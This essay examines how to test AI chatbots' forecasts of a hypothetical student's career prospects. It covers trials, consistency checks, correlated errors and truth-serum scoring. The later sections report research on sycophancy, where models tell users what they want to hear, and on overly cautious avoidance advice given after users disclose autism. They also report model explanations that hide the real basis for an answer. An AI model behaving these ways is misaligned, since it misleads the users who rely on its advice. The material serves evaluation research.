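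This estimates the prospects of people who gave up because of the advice, which ordinary records can't supply. It assumes that the forecast doesn't lead anyone to apply out of defiance who would otherwise have stayed away. It also assumes that the forecast affects whether people get places only through their decision to apply, which forecast invariance also requires. If the forecast also demoralised the 40 who persisted, and 12 of them would otherwise have got places, then the 60 account for only 16 of the 28 places in the other group, and their success rate is 27%.

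### A coin toss about quitting a job

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) reports the largest experiment of this kind on life decisions. The economist Steven Levitt used a website he launched in January 2013 to recruit people who were struggling with a choice. They picked a question from a list or wrote their own, and the site tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later, and about 30% also named a friend or relative whom he could ask. He had 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,203 about going back to school and 893 about starting a business.

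People followed the coin toss more often than chance would predict. In the 2016 working paper, Levitt reports that about 63% of respondents had followed it after two months, where 50% would mean it had no influence. For the decisions that outside raters considered important, the figure was 56% at both surveys, so people who got heads on those questions were about 12 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails.

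Among people facing important decisions, those whose coin toss came up for change were, on average, happier six months later and more satisfied with their decision than those whose toss came up against it. Levitt finds this hard to reconcile with standard economic theory, because people who are truly undecided should do about equally well either way. He suggests that people are too cautious about large changes.

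The outcome here is as subjective as whether Mara would be happy as a mathematician. Levitt could still measure an effect on it because he fixed in advance whose reports counted and when, and because random assignment had made the groups alike. He didn't have to define happiness, but anyone who doubts that a rating from 1 to 10 captures it will also doubt the result.

The sample gives other reasons for doubt. The participants were willing to let a website toss a coin about decisions as serious as whether to end a marriage, and Levitt himself says they are far from representative. He had 8,159 completed surveys at six months, just over a third of the number of tosses. If people who followed the coin and regretted it were less willing to reply, the change would look better than it was.

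The coin's small effect on behaviour magnifies such errors. To estimate the effect of the change itself, Levitt in effect attributes the whole difference between heads and tails to the 12% or so whose decisions the coin changed, which multiplies the difference by more than eight. If biased replies made the heads group look just 0.1 points happier on the ten-point scale, the estimated effect of the change would be nearly 0.9 points too high. Levitt considers many sources of bias and concludes that they probably inflate the coin's estimated influence on decisions, but that there is less reason to expect strong bias in the estimated effect on happiness.

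It is also unclear what the result implies for Mara. She already studies mathematics, so the change would be switching to economics, and a preference for change would favour taking the chatbot's hint. Six months is too soon to judge a research career. The coin toss does show that advice containing no information about a person can still change an important decision.

### Feedback before course registration

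A trial in Vietnam comes much closer to Mara's situation. Nguyen, Pham Thi Kim and To The (2026), in *AI Engagement, Belief Formation, and Human Capital Investment*, registered a plan to randomise 360 students who are about to choose between a standard course and a harder one. The students fall into three groups of 120:

- A control group registers as usual.
- A practice group spends 30 minutes on problems from the harder course with an AI tool, which helps with the work but may not comment on the student's ability or chances.
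- A feedback group has the same session, and at the end the tool tells each student what she handled well, where she struggled and what percentage chance she has of passing the harder course.

Comparing the feedback group with the practice group isolates the effect of the judgement, since both got the same help with the mathematics. The main outcome is whether a student enrols in the harder course. The researchers will also record how her estimate of her own chances changed and what grade she earned. If feedback leads more students to enrol in the harder course and they do well there, it probably corrected some students' underestimates of their chances. If more enrol and do badly, the tool may have overestimated their chances, though marks may also just be lower in harder courses.

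The trial runs until the end of January 2027, and the registry lists no results. The eventual results may be inconclusive. Nguyen and colleagues want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in enrolment from 35% to 47%, at a significance level of 2.5% because they make two comparisons. By the standard formula, 120 students per group give only about a 37% chance, and reaching 80% would take about 315 per group. Sorting students by past marks before randomising helps a little, and adding a second year group, which the plan allows if recruitment falls short, could raise the chance to about 67%.

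The design also can't isolate the effect of a discouraging prediction. It randomises who gets feedback, but whether a student hears 30% or 80% depends on her own work. If students who hear 30% avoid the harder course, the cause could be the number or the half hour they had just spent failing at its problems. Also, the tool estimates the chance of passing, while students estimate their chance of a B or better, so a student who hears "70%" and says "50%" may agree with the tool completely.

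Still, this trial follows real choices and real grades. Wang (2026), in *Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, registered a quicker study in which 93 students in Shenzhen played job seekers and rated six jobs, some of them with advice from a language model. The study measures how highly they rated the jobs that matched the invented job seeker's skills, and Wang used the AI advice to help confirm which jobs matched. A positive result would therefore show that the students followed the advice, but would reveal little about whether it was good.

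### Testing whether forecasts change outcomes

Sometimes researchers only need to know whether a forecast affects what it predicts. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, July 2026) presents a test for this. Researchers give each person one of two predictions at random, wait for the outcomes, and compare the groups with a standard significance test. Without randomisation the comparison would mislead. If a chatbot can tell stronger students from weaker ones, the students it encourages will do better than those it discourages even if its words have no effect.

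If the success rates after the two predictions are a and b, the number of people needed in each group at the usual 5% level is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

With this many people, the expected difference would only just reach statistical significance, so the test would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% would require roughly twice as many people.

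| Success rates after the two predictions | Per group, by the formula | Per group, for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 12 | about 24 |
| 50% and 45% | 767 | about 1,570 |
| 3% and 2% | 1,873 | about 3,830 |

An effect as large as the one in the first row would show up in a single class. The bottom row is closer to Mara's department, where 3% of students become research mathematicians. If discouragement cut that to 2%, the department would lose a third of its future mathematicians. With 200 students a year, it would take about 19 years to recruit enough people for an even chance of detecting the drop. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases that can't be resolved with the available data.

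They knew of no dataset built to study such effects, so they tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items on the page at random. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section but not detectably in the women's. The effect in the men's section was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time. Shoppers don't read an item's position as a judgement of their prospects, so the result is of little use for understanding predictions about careers.

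The test can also miss large effects that cancel out, for example if telling students "you will probably fail" makes half of them do better and the other half do worse by the same amount. A negative result therefore doesn't show that forecasts are harmless, though a positive one is evidence that they have an effect.

### Whether anyone should randomise discouragement

Taken literally, the test requires telling some promising students, chosen at random, that they will fail. Defenders can point out that chatbots already discourage people without anyone knowing whether this helps or hurts them. A trial exposes a few hundred people to that risk for a limited time and might protect everyone who asks later. Doctors accept similar reasoning when they don't know which of two treatments is better.

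The comparison fails in two ways. A doctor in such a trial believes that either treatment might be better for the patient, while a researcher who hands out random verdicts knows they have no basis. The harm may also be irreversible. A student who misses registration because of a random "no" can lose the year even if she learns the truth a month later. Asking for consent protects her, but if she knows the verdict may be random, she will probably take it less seriously, and the trial will then underestimate the effect of a verdict she believes.

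Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that where a predictive model's effects are subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to use the model at all unless another method can detect those effects. It is reasonable to hold a university to this standard before it buys a model, but the standard is harder to apply to general chatbots, which millions of people already ask about their futures.

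Levitt avoided the problem because his coin made no claim about anyone. Participants knew it was random, consented, and often did what it told them. The Vietnamese trial avoids it as well, since every student in the feedback group gets the tool's actual assessment and knows beforehand that one is coming. Several other designs can measure the effect of advice without lying to anybody:

- Researchers can withhold the judgement from a random half, as in the example with 400 students. The students who never see it lose something only if the judgement is worth having, which is what the trial is meant to find out.
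- They can delay it. If half the students get their answer before registration and half just after, the difference in course choices shows its effect, and everybody gets an answer in the end. Longer-term comparisons are weaker, because by then both groups have heard it.
- They can randomise encouragement, for instance by inviting half of the doubtful students to sit in on the hard seminar. If the invitation persuades some of them to enrol, the calculation used for the 60 deterred applicants gives the success rate of those it persuaded.
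- They can vary the wording of a true statement. "You have a 10% chance" and "your chance is three times the average for your year" both describe Mara's forecast accurately, and a company could learn a good deal from who gives up after each.

The last design is the easiest for a chatbot company to run, and its users are the least likely to realise they are in an experiment. They should still have a say in it, because being shown one true statement rather than another can end a person's career as effectively as being told a false one.

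### What a trial can tell one student

A trial measures the average effect of advice on whatever outcome the researchers chose. In the example with 400 students, the forecast looks harmful if the outcome is the number of doctoral places. If the researchers had asked about happiness five years later, they might have found that most of the 60 were glad to have become economists. Researchers can't use a trial to decide which of those outcomes to judge the advice by, or to show that the effect was the same for everyone.

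Suppose Mara saw the forecast and was one of the 160 students who then didn't apply. Judging by the other group, about 100 of the 160 wouldn't have applied anyway, another 36 or so would have applied and been turned down, and about 24 would have got a place. The data don't show which of these is true of Mara. Comparing students with similar marks or similar jobs might narrow it down a little, if the trial were large enough. Otherwise, the best available estimate is a 15% chance (24 in 160) that she missed out on a place because of the forecast, and that figure describes the 160 students as a group.

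## Checks that need no outcome

A trial takes hundreds of students and a year or more, but Mara can test the chatbot's answer this evening. She can open a new conversation and ask for her chance of failing instead of succeeding, mention which answer she hopes for, or ask another chatbot the same question. None of these checks requires knowing how her career turns out. A bad result can prove that something is wrong with the answer, but a good result is usually much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

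### Asking about success and failure separately

The simplest consistency check, a test of whether a system's answers agree with one another, needs only two questions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, described 60 situations to language models, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop considering online sales. They asked each model for the chance of success and, in a separate call, for the chance of failure. From the two percentages they calculated

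Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Suppose a chatbot gives Mara a 70% chance of getting a doctoral place and, in a new conversation, a 45% chance of not getting one. The second answer implies a 55% chance of success, so the Skew is 70 − 55 = +15. The two answers can't both be right, whatever happens to her application, but the check doesn't show which one is wrong.

All 16 models were inconsistent. Fourteen had a positive average Skew, up to +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative averages of −5.1 and −7.7. The inconsistency arose only when the models had to estimate the probability themselves. When a scenario gave the probability, every model repeated it and the Skew disappeared.

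The formula for Skew can be rearranged as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the result. Skew therefore doesn't justify Cho and Koshiyama's labels of "optimistic" for a positive value and "pessimistic" for a negative one. A model that answers "50" for success and "65" for failure also has a Skew of +15, though it leans towards failure. A model that answers "90" for success and "10" for failure when the chance is even is far too optimistic, but its Skew is 0.

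Their own figures include such a case. In a smaller set of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave success an average of 48.1% and failure 55.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 43.4% and 48.9%. Both models rated failure more likely than success, Gemini by the wider margin, yet by skew Gemini counts as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic. Skew is better understood as how far a model overstates or understates whatever outcome the question mentions. That still matters to Mara, because "Could I make it?" and "Would I fail?" can get answers that don't match.

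The later stages of training seem to affect the Skew greatly. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models, which had learned only to continue text, with chat versions that their developers had trained further to answer questions. The further training lowered the Skew by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

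### More rules that true answers must obey

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general method. A tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in some way, asks each one separately, and looks for answers that break the rule. Here are some rules applied to Mara, with invented answers that break them:

| Rule | Answers that break it |
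|---|---|
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | "Will I get a place?" 40%; "Will a department admit me?" 25% |
| A step can't be less likely than a result that requires it | Finishing a doctorate 8%; getting a post that requires one 10% |
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | Getting a place 40%; finishing if she gets one 50%; doing both 30% |
| The overall chance is the weighted average of the separate cases | Getting a place 30%; strong reference 50%; place with one 40%, without one 10% |

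In the last row, the weighted average is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, which is 5 points below the direct answer. Whatever the right figure is, at least one of the two estimates is off by 2.5 points or more.

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 against such rules with questions about events years away. They scored violations from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 had strong violations in 11% of the tests that paired an event with its opposite, 12.5% of those that reworded a question, and 59% of those that applied a rule about conditional probabilities.

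A system can fail such tests and still perform very well. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, but Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimated chance of winning by up to 69%, although this made no difference to the game. The failure shows that an evaluation was badly wrong, not that the program plays badly. Likewise, one pair of contradictory answers gives Mara a reason to distrust those answers, but she would need many such pairs to show that a chatbot is unreliable in general.

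There is also an exception, which Fluri and colleagues acknowledge, for forecasts that affect what they predict. In the hard seminar example, "20%" and "60%" would each have been accurate if Mara had heard only that figure. A chatbot that gave one figure in one conversation and the other in the next would still fail the rewording test.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit it would give a bettor. Suppose the chatbot had to buy bets at its own prices. Someone could sell it a ticket that pays $1 if Mara gets a place for 70 cents, and one that pays $1 if she doesn't for 45 cents. The seller collects $1.15 and pays out exactly $1, so he gains 15 cents whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues use a version in which prices move as the bettor trades.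 For an event and its opposite, with stated chances p and r, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

Answers of 70% and 45% give a value of 0.024. Any value of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, and answers of 50% and 60% would give roughly 0.01.

They applied ten checks to eight language models, prompted in various ways, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on events that had since been settled. The rule in the third row of the table was the most informative. Forecasters that broke it more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation between inconsistency and Brier score of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. The success-and-failure check, the kind OptimismBench uses, was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on this check tended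 to be slightly less accurate.

Even the high correlations come from a small set of models, and Paleka and colleagues point out that better models are both more consistent and more accurate. That doesn't mean making a model consistent will make it accurate. When they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. They trained a second model to read the forecaster's predictions and reasoning on several linked questions and revise the predictions together. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Another method they tried removed all the inconsistency but made the score 4% worse.

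A system can easily be consistent without knowing anything. In an example from *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a system passes all of the paper's tests on questions with three possible answers by giving every answer a 1/3 chance and every "not this answer" a 2/3 chance. For Mara, a chatbot that always said "10%" for success and "90%" for failure would pass the two-question check even if her real chance of success were 40%. Developers can also train systems to pass, according to studies that *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites, and passing will mean less as they start to do so. Fluri and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. It did better on the success-and-failure check and somewhat worse on rewording.

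### Newer models

Inconsistencies have become hard to find in the best models of late 2026, at least on puzzles. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the weighted-average rule. Each puzzle supplied records, such as an inspection log or the track records of several news sources, and the models had to work out the cases themselves. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed from the weighted average of its other answers by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

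GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse, with equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly changed when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging its answers across several wordings would remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps tended to persist under every wording, so averaging wouldn't help.

The puzzles had exact answers, so Potash could check whether inconsistency was a sign of error. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this is arithmetic, since two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Still, if a chatbot's direct estimate for Mara is far from the one its other answers imply, she has less reason to rely on either.

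She should ask each question in a new conversation, because a chatbot with access to its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking questions separately with asking them together on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models' rating of a combination of two statements, minus their rating of one of the statements alone, was 2 to 3 points higher when the questions were asked separately.

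### Evidence that moves the answer the wrong way

A judgement should also respond to evidence. If Mara's marks go up and everything else stays the same, the system's estimate of her chance of a place shouldn't go down. Someone can test this by changing one relevant fact, asking again and comparing the two estimates. If the estimate falls, at least one of the two is wrong, provided the change really does improve her chance.

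Cho and Koshiyama strengthened the evidence in steps and checked whether the models' estimates moved in the right direction. For the five models tested in English, the estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. Across ten languages, the highest rate was 47%, for Gemini 3 Flash in Japanese. The same models almost never broke the rule that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone, so we can't infer much about how a model will do on one kind of check from how it does on another. In earlier tests by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to 78 of 1,560 defendants but granted it to them when the researchers made their criminal records worse.

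An estimate should change by the right amount as well as in the right direction. Adding one encouraging sentence to a scenario, for example about a founder's ten years of experience, raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about 13 to 15 points. Deciding whether ten years of experience should raise an estimate by 15 points or 2 requires data on founders, because no consistency rule can determine the right amount.

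### What the asker hopes to hear

Other details, such as the answer a user hopes for, shouldn't change the judgement at all. Researchers call it "sycophancy" when a model tends to tell users what they want to hear. To test for it, Mara could send the same description of herself twice, adding "I'm hoping you'll say yes" to one copy and "I'm hoping you'll talk me out of it" to the other. A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so she would need to send each copy many times and compare the averages. The copies should differ only in the answer she hopes for. If one also said that she had loved mathematics since she was ten, a higher figure could be reasonable, because people who love a subject may work harder at it.

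Mrinank Sharma and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Five assistants gave warmer feedback on the same text when users said they liked it, and harsher feedback when users said they disliked it. The problem persists in newer models. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 of them endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Users rated the flattering replies higher and were more willing to use such a model again. A company that judged its career advice by users' ratings would therefore tend to reward flattery.

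Cho and Koshiyama found no sign of sycophancy in the probability estimates of the two models they tested. Changing the subject of a scenario from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend" moved the average estimate by less than 2 points in either model. But "you" alone doesn't reveal which answer the user wants, and the researchers told the models to act as outside observers and disregard whether an outcome would be good or bad, which a student confiding in a chatbot doesn't do.

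If the chatbot's answer changes when Mara expresses different hopes, she knows that part of it reflects her wishes rather than her prospects. An answer that stays the same may still be wrong, since a chatbot that says "3%" to every student would also pass this check.

### Traits that may or may not matter

The same method can test whether an answer depends on a personal trait. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) applied it to autism in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*. According to Petrova (2026), in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*, the researchers wrote hundreds of everyday dilemmas around twelve stereotypes about autistic people, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance. In each dilemma, a model had to choose between two actions. The researchers first confirmed that describing the user as having the stereotypical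 trait changed the advice. They then removed the description and varied only whether the user mentioned being autistic.

Researchers collected 345,000 responses from six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the models recommended avoidance more often when the user mentioned autism. In one scenario, a model recommended declining a social invitation nearly 75% of the time when the user mentioned autism, compared with about 15% when the user didn't. In dating scenarios, another model advised against romance nearly 70% of the time when the user mentioned autism. The prompts were artificial, and real users would probably say more about themselves than one sentence, so the diagnosis might have less effect on the advice they get.

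The results show that the diagnosis changed the advice, but not that the change was a mistake. When Wohn and colleagues showed the results to eleven autistic adults, some found the cautious advice insulting or childish, while others felt that it protected them from exhaustion. The interview guide also had participants give their own advice before they saw the models' responses, and say whether knowing that the person was autistic would change it. This comparison is sensible because some friends would also take the diagnosis into account.

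A trait is relevant to a forecast if it changes the chances of people who are alike in everything else the chatbot knows. Mara's twenty hours a week of shop work are clearly relevant, because they leave her less time for mathematics. An autism diagnosis might be weak evidence about whether a stranger would enjoy a noisy party. It should hardly count if she has just said that she loves noisy parties, because the diagnosis was only a proxy for that information. A tougher version of the experiment would include such a statement. If the model's advice were still to stay at home, it would give a stereotype more weight than her own statement, which is much harder to defend.

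Whether a fact is relevant also depends on what is being judged. Suppose women in Mara's field get fewer permanent posts than men with the same record because hiring committees prefer men. Then her sex is relevant to whether she *will* get a post, but not to whether she *could* do the research. If a chatbot lowers its estimate of her ability because of her sex, it wrongly treats the committees' preference as evidence of what she can do.

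A tester should compare a description that includes the trait with one that leaves it out, not with one that tells the chatbot to ignore it. Jhang cites research by Christian and Mazor that treats these as different interventions. Leaving out the word may not be enough if the name of a school or club gives the trait away.

### When several models agree

If one chatbot gives Mara a 10% chance and a second gives her 40%, at least one of them is wrong. If both give her 10%, their agreement is good evidence only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

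Different AI models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and 20 on a set of résumés. Pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong. In one extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so agreement among the best models is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if their errors were independent.

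*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a vote among models may add little. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

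A standard formula shows why more models don't help much. If n models have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 15 models and a correlation of 0.6, that is 15/9.4, or about 1.6. With a million models it is still less than 1.7. Mara could ask every chatbot on the market and have little more than one and a half opinions.

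Asking one chatbot repeatedly and averaging its answers reduces random variation. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their forecaster, the Brier score improved by 6.6%. But averaging won't help if the chatbot underrates everyone who went to a little-known school, because it will do so in every run.

### Rewarding honest opinions

Human experts also may not say what they think. A mathematician who finds Mara promising might keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to disagree. Paying people to match the majority would make this worse. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers.

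Each person gives an opinion and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score has two parts:

score = ln(actual share for your answer / average predicted share for your answer) + α × Σ [actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)]

The average is a geometric mean, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α is a positive weight. The first part rewards people whose answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part rewards good predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when they are exactly right.

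Suppose a large panel of mathematicians reads Mara's file. They all know that either 60% or 20% of mathematicians find a file like hers promising, and they consider the two equally likely. A reader who finds it promising treats her own opinion as evidence about the others and raises the chance of the 60% case to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%, so she predicts that 50% of the panel will say "promising". A reader who doesn't find it promising predicts 33%.

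If the real share is 60% and everyone is honest, the average prediction for "promising" is 0.5^0.6 × 0.333^0.4, or about 42.5%. Those who said "promising" score ln(0.60/0.425) = 0.34, and the others score −0.34. If the real share is 20%, the scores are −0.59 and +0.24. Each reader weighs these scores by how likely she thinks each case is, which gives the following expected values for the first part of the score:

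| | Says "promising" | Says "not promising" |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the file promising | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Doesn't find it promising | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of reader do best by saying what they think, even though the one who finds the file promising expects only half of the panel to agree with her. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. It requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and expect each other to be honest. If everyone else swapped the two answers, each person would do best by swapping them too.

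The formula doesn't account for what happens to Mara. If most of the panel likes her file because she writes well, they will get the best scores by honestly saying so, but they may still be wrong about her mathematics. A low score doesn't prove that someone lied, since an honest opinion can be rarer than expected. The method is even less suited to chatbots, because ten copies of one model don't provide ten independent judgments of a file, and the score works as an incentive only if a developer trains the model to earn it.

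In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to look for the truth. Their method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that it isn't expect to be outnumbered, so "no" gets more votes than the group predicts. The method beat majority voting on several kinds of question with known answers. It relies on some people knowing something that the others don't, and there may be no such people for a question about Mara's next fifteen years.

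### Grading the reasons

Mara can also ask the chatbot to explain its figure and then check the explanation. Four things are worth checking:

| What to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Facts about the person | The chatbot mentions a failed exam that Mara never took |
| Base rate | It gives a success rate with no source, or one for a different group or definition of success |
| Missing information | It doesn't mention that it has seen no research by her and no opinion from a lecturer |
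| Fit between reasons and confidence | The reasons point one way and the figure the other |

The last check can be made fairly exact. The base rate in Mara's year is 3%, which is odds of 3 to 97. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, about 3.6 times as high. To move from 3% to 10%, the chatbot needs facts about her that are, taken together, about 3.6 times as common among students who succeed as among those who don't. If its reasons are that she works in a shop and has no number theorist in her department, they should lower her chance below 3%. In that case, either the explanation leaves out something promising about her or the 10% didn't come from the base rate.

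An explanation that fails on any of these points doesn't support the figure, though the figure may still be right. Even a good explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models examples in which the correct option was always "A". This made the models more likely to choose "A" on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Mara can test for this by changing a fact the chatbot cites. If it gives her shop job as the reason for the figure, she can ask again without mentioning the job. If the figure stays at 10%, the job wasn't the reason.

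There is some evidence that good reasons go with accurate forecasts. *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal about Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?* (2022), by Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, examines written explanations from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters referred more often to groups of similar past cases and were more likely to weigh conflicting views. This difference between good and poor forecasters doesn't show that adding a base rate to a particular explanation improves the forecast. A chatbot can also learn to include a base rate in every answer, whether or not it affects its estimate.

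For language models, the evidence is less direct. When Yuan and colleagues hid the forecaster's reasoning from the model that revised the forecasts, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning evidently contained useful information that the forecasts alone didn't. But the model that extracted it had been trained on outcomes, and a person with a checklist might not do as well.

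The length of a system's reasoning is a poor substitute for these checks. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer and Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 4,400, yet Gemini was significantly less consistent. A reader would do better to check one fact and the source of one base rate than to trust an argument because it is long.
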